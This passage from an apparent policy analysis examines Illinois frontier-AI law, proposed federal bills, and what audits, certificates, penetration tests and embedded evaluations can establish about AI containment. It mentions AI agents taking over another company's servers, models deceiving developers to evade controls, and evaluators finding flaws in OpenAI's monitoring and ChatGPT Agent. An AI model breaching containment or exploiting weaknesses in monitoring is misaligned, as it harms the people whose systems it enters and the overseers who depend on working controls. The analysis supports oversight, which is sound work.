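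The fines are also small. For a company that only just meets the Illinois revenue threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue. Delaying a model could cost much more. Companies may worry more about the publicity and the investigation than about the fine.

### What developers have to report

Illinois requires developers to report a *critical safety incident* within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Loss of control and theft of model weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

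The breach of Hugging Face caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. It would qualify only under the remaining part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception would also have to happen outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report, even though agents had taken control of another company's servers.

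This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to learn from containment failures. Breaches that harm nobody are valuable warnings, because the same weakness could do much more damage with a more capable model. A better rule would require a report whenever a model crosses a boundary that its developer meant to enforce and reaches an outside system, whether or not it causes damage.

Illinois partly makes up for this with its rules on internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report them internally, with monthly updates on the investigation. An employee who sees warnings like those at OpenAI in May and June 2026 could report them under the law if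 the danger meets its high threshold.

### State laws and Congress

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because the major developers operate in all three states. The federal government has tried to limit such laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes.

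Two federal bills would require more than the states do. Crowell & Moring reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would make companies maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems, which is a direct containment requirement. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

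*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors, is reworking it so that it overrides only less strict state laws. Its other author had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, so companies should plan around the state laws for now.

### What an outside check can establish

If a supplier tells the office firm that its sandbox is secure, the firm can ask who else has checked. The answer might be any of these:

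| Check | What the checker looks at | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificate | Policies, roles and records | The company has a process for managing risk and follows it | Whether a particular sandbox holds |
| Compliance audit | The company's conduct against a law or its own framework | The company did what it promised | Whether it promised enough |
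| Embedded evaluation | Internal code, documents and staff, over some weeks | How safeguards really work, including faults that staff have missed | Whether they still work after the evaluators leave |
| Penetration test | The system itself, under attack | A specific way through exists | No other way through exists |

A certificate is the easiest of these to overvalue because it covers only what is in its scope. A supplier could certify the department that runs its chatbot, while the firm rents a coding agent from a different department. The firm should read the scope, then ask for the list of controls that the supplier left out.

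Penetration tests give the strongest evidence of weakness. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's team found two previously unknown flaws that could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The team first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but after more work it found an attack that succeeded about half the time.

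Embedded evaluators can see much more than other outsiders. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards in a 2026 review, but had not verified the fixes when they announced their findings in October. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher for three weeks. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it.

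OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what had been removed. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. That is a fair reason to keep some details private, but readers then can't judge what is missing.

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) handled this better. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models to assess the risk from agents used inside the companies. METR published a statement that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets companies protect their secrets while helping readers judge how far to trust the result.

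UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that Sam Altman promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to employees'. If companies keep such promises, restrictions on publishing may become a bigger limitation than restrictions on access, because a company that can end an evaluation or choose which findings become public still controls what outsiders learn.

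### Whether audits should be mandatory

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, an auditor must check each year whether the company has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks, which among other things requires the company to follow its own framework. The auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses internal controls and explains any material deviation. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

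The main argument for outside checks is that most of what outsiders know about containment at AI companies comes from those companies. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that other state laws and parts of the EU's rules rely on what developers assess and disclose themselves. Even an honest developer can be wrong. Anthropic believed its test machines were offline, and its staff took months to discover that they weren't.

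An auditor who tried to open a website from a test machine would have discovered that mistake within minutes, but one who only read the documents would have found the same false belief written down. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and to have technical expertise available, but it doesn't require them to test anything. Auditors should still run tests, on a sample of environments that the company doesn't choose.

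Critics can also object that nobody has settled what an AI audit should measure. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, made this point at a panel and suggested using established standards bodies to create objective measures (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). An audit against a vague framework may be worse than no audit if it falsely reassures customers and they relax their own checks. But companies and auditors are unlikely to agree on good measures until somebody has to use them, and the 2028 start date leaves time to develop some.

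Conflicts of interest are harder to remove. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator on the same panel, said his colleagues were considering how to handle companies that select and pay their own auditors. Illinois forbids developers and auditors to have a financial interest in each other, or to agree on payment that depends on the result. But the developer still picks the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. A state agency could avoid this by assigning auditors from an approved list and collecting the fee.

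Cost is a weak objection to auditing the companies that Illinois covers. A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost a company at the threshold 1% of its annual revenue, and the largest developers a far smaller share. But cost is a strong objection to auditing every deployer. The office firm's refund agent can pay out at most £600 a day, so a £50,000 audit would cost more than the agent could lose in 80 days. The firm would get better value from paying an engineer to spend a few days trying to break the agent's limits.

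The shortage of qualified auditors is more serious, because auditors must understand both advanced models and computer security, and many people with that knowledge work for the companies to be audited. The METR and Redwood review of one monitoring system at one company took two people three weeks, or six weeks of work in total. If a full audit took ten times as much work, a state auditing eight developers once a year would need 480 weeks of work, or roughly ten full-time auditors.

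That seems achievable by 2028 for a handful of large developers, even if the estimate is several times too low. There would not be enough experts to audit thousands of deployers, and spreading them that thinly would probably lead to audits that check only paperwork. On balance, mandatory audits of the largest developers seem justified, provided auditors test real boundaries and can publish what they find. For everyone else, a customer's right to run its own tests on a supplier's product would do more good than a certificate.
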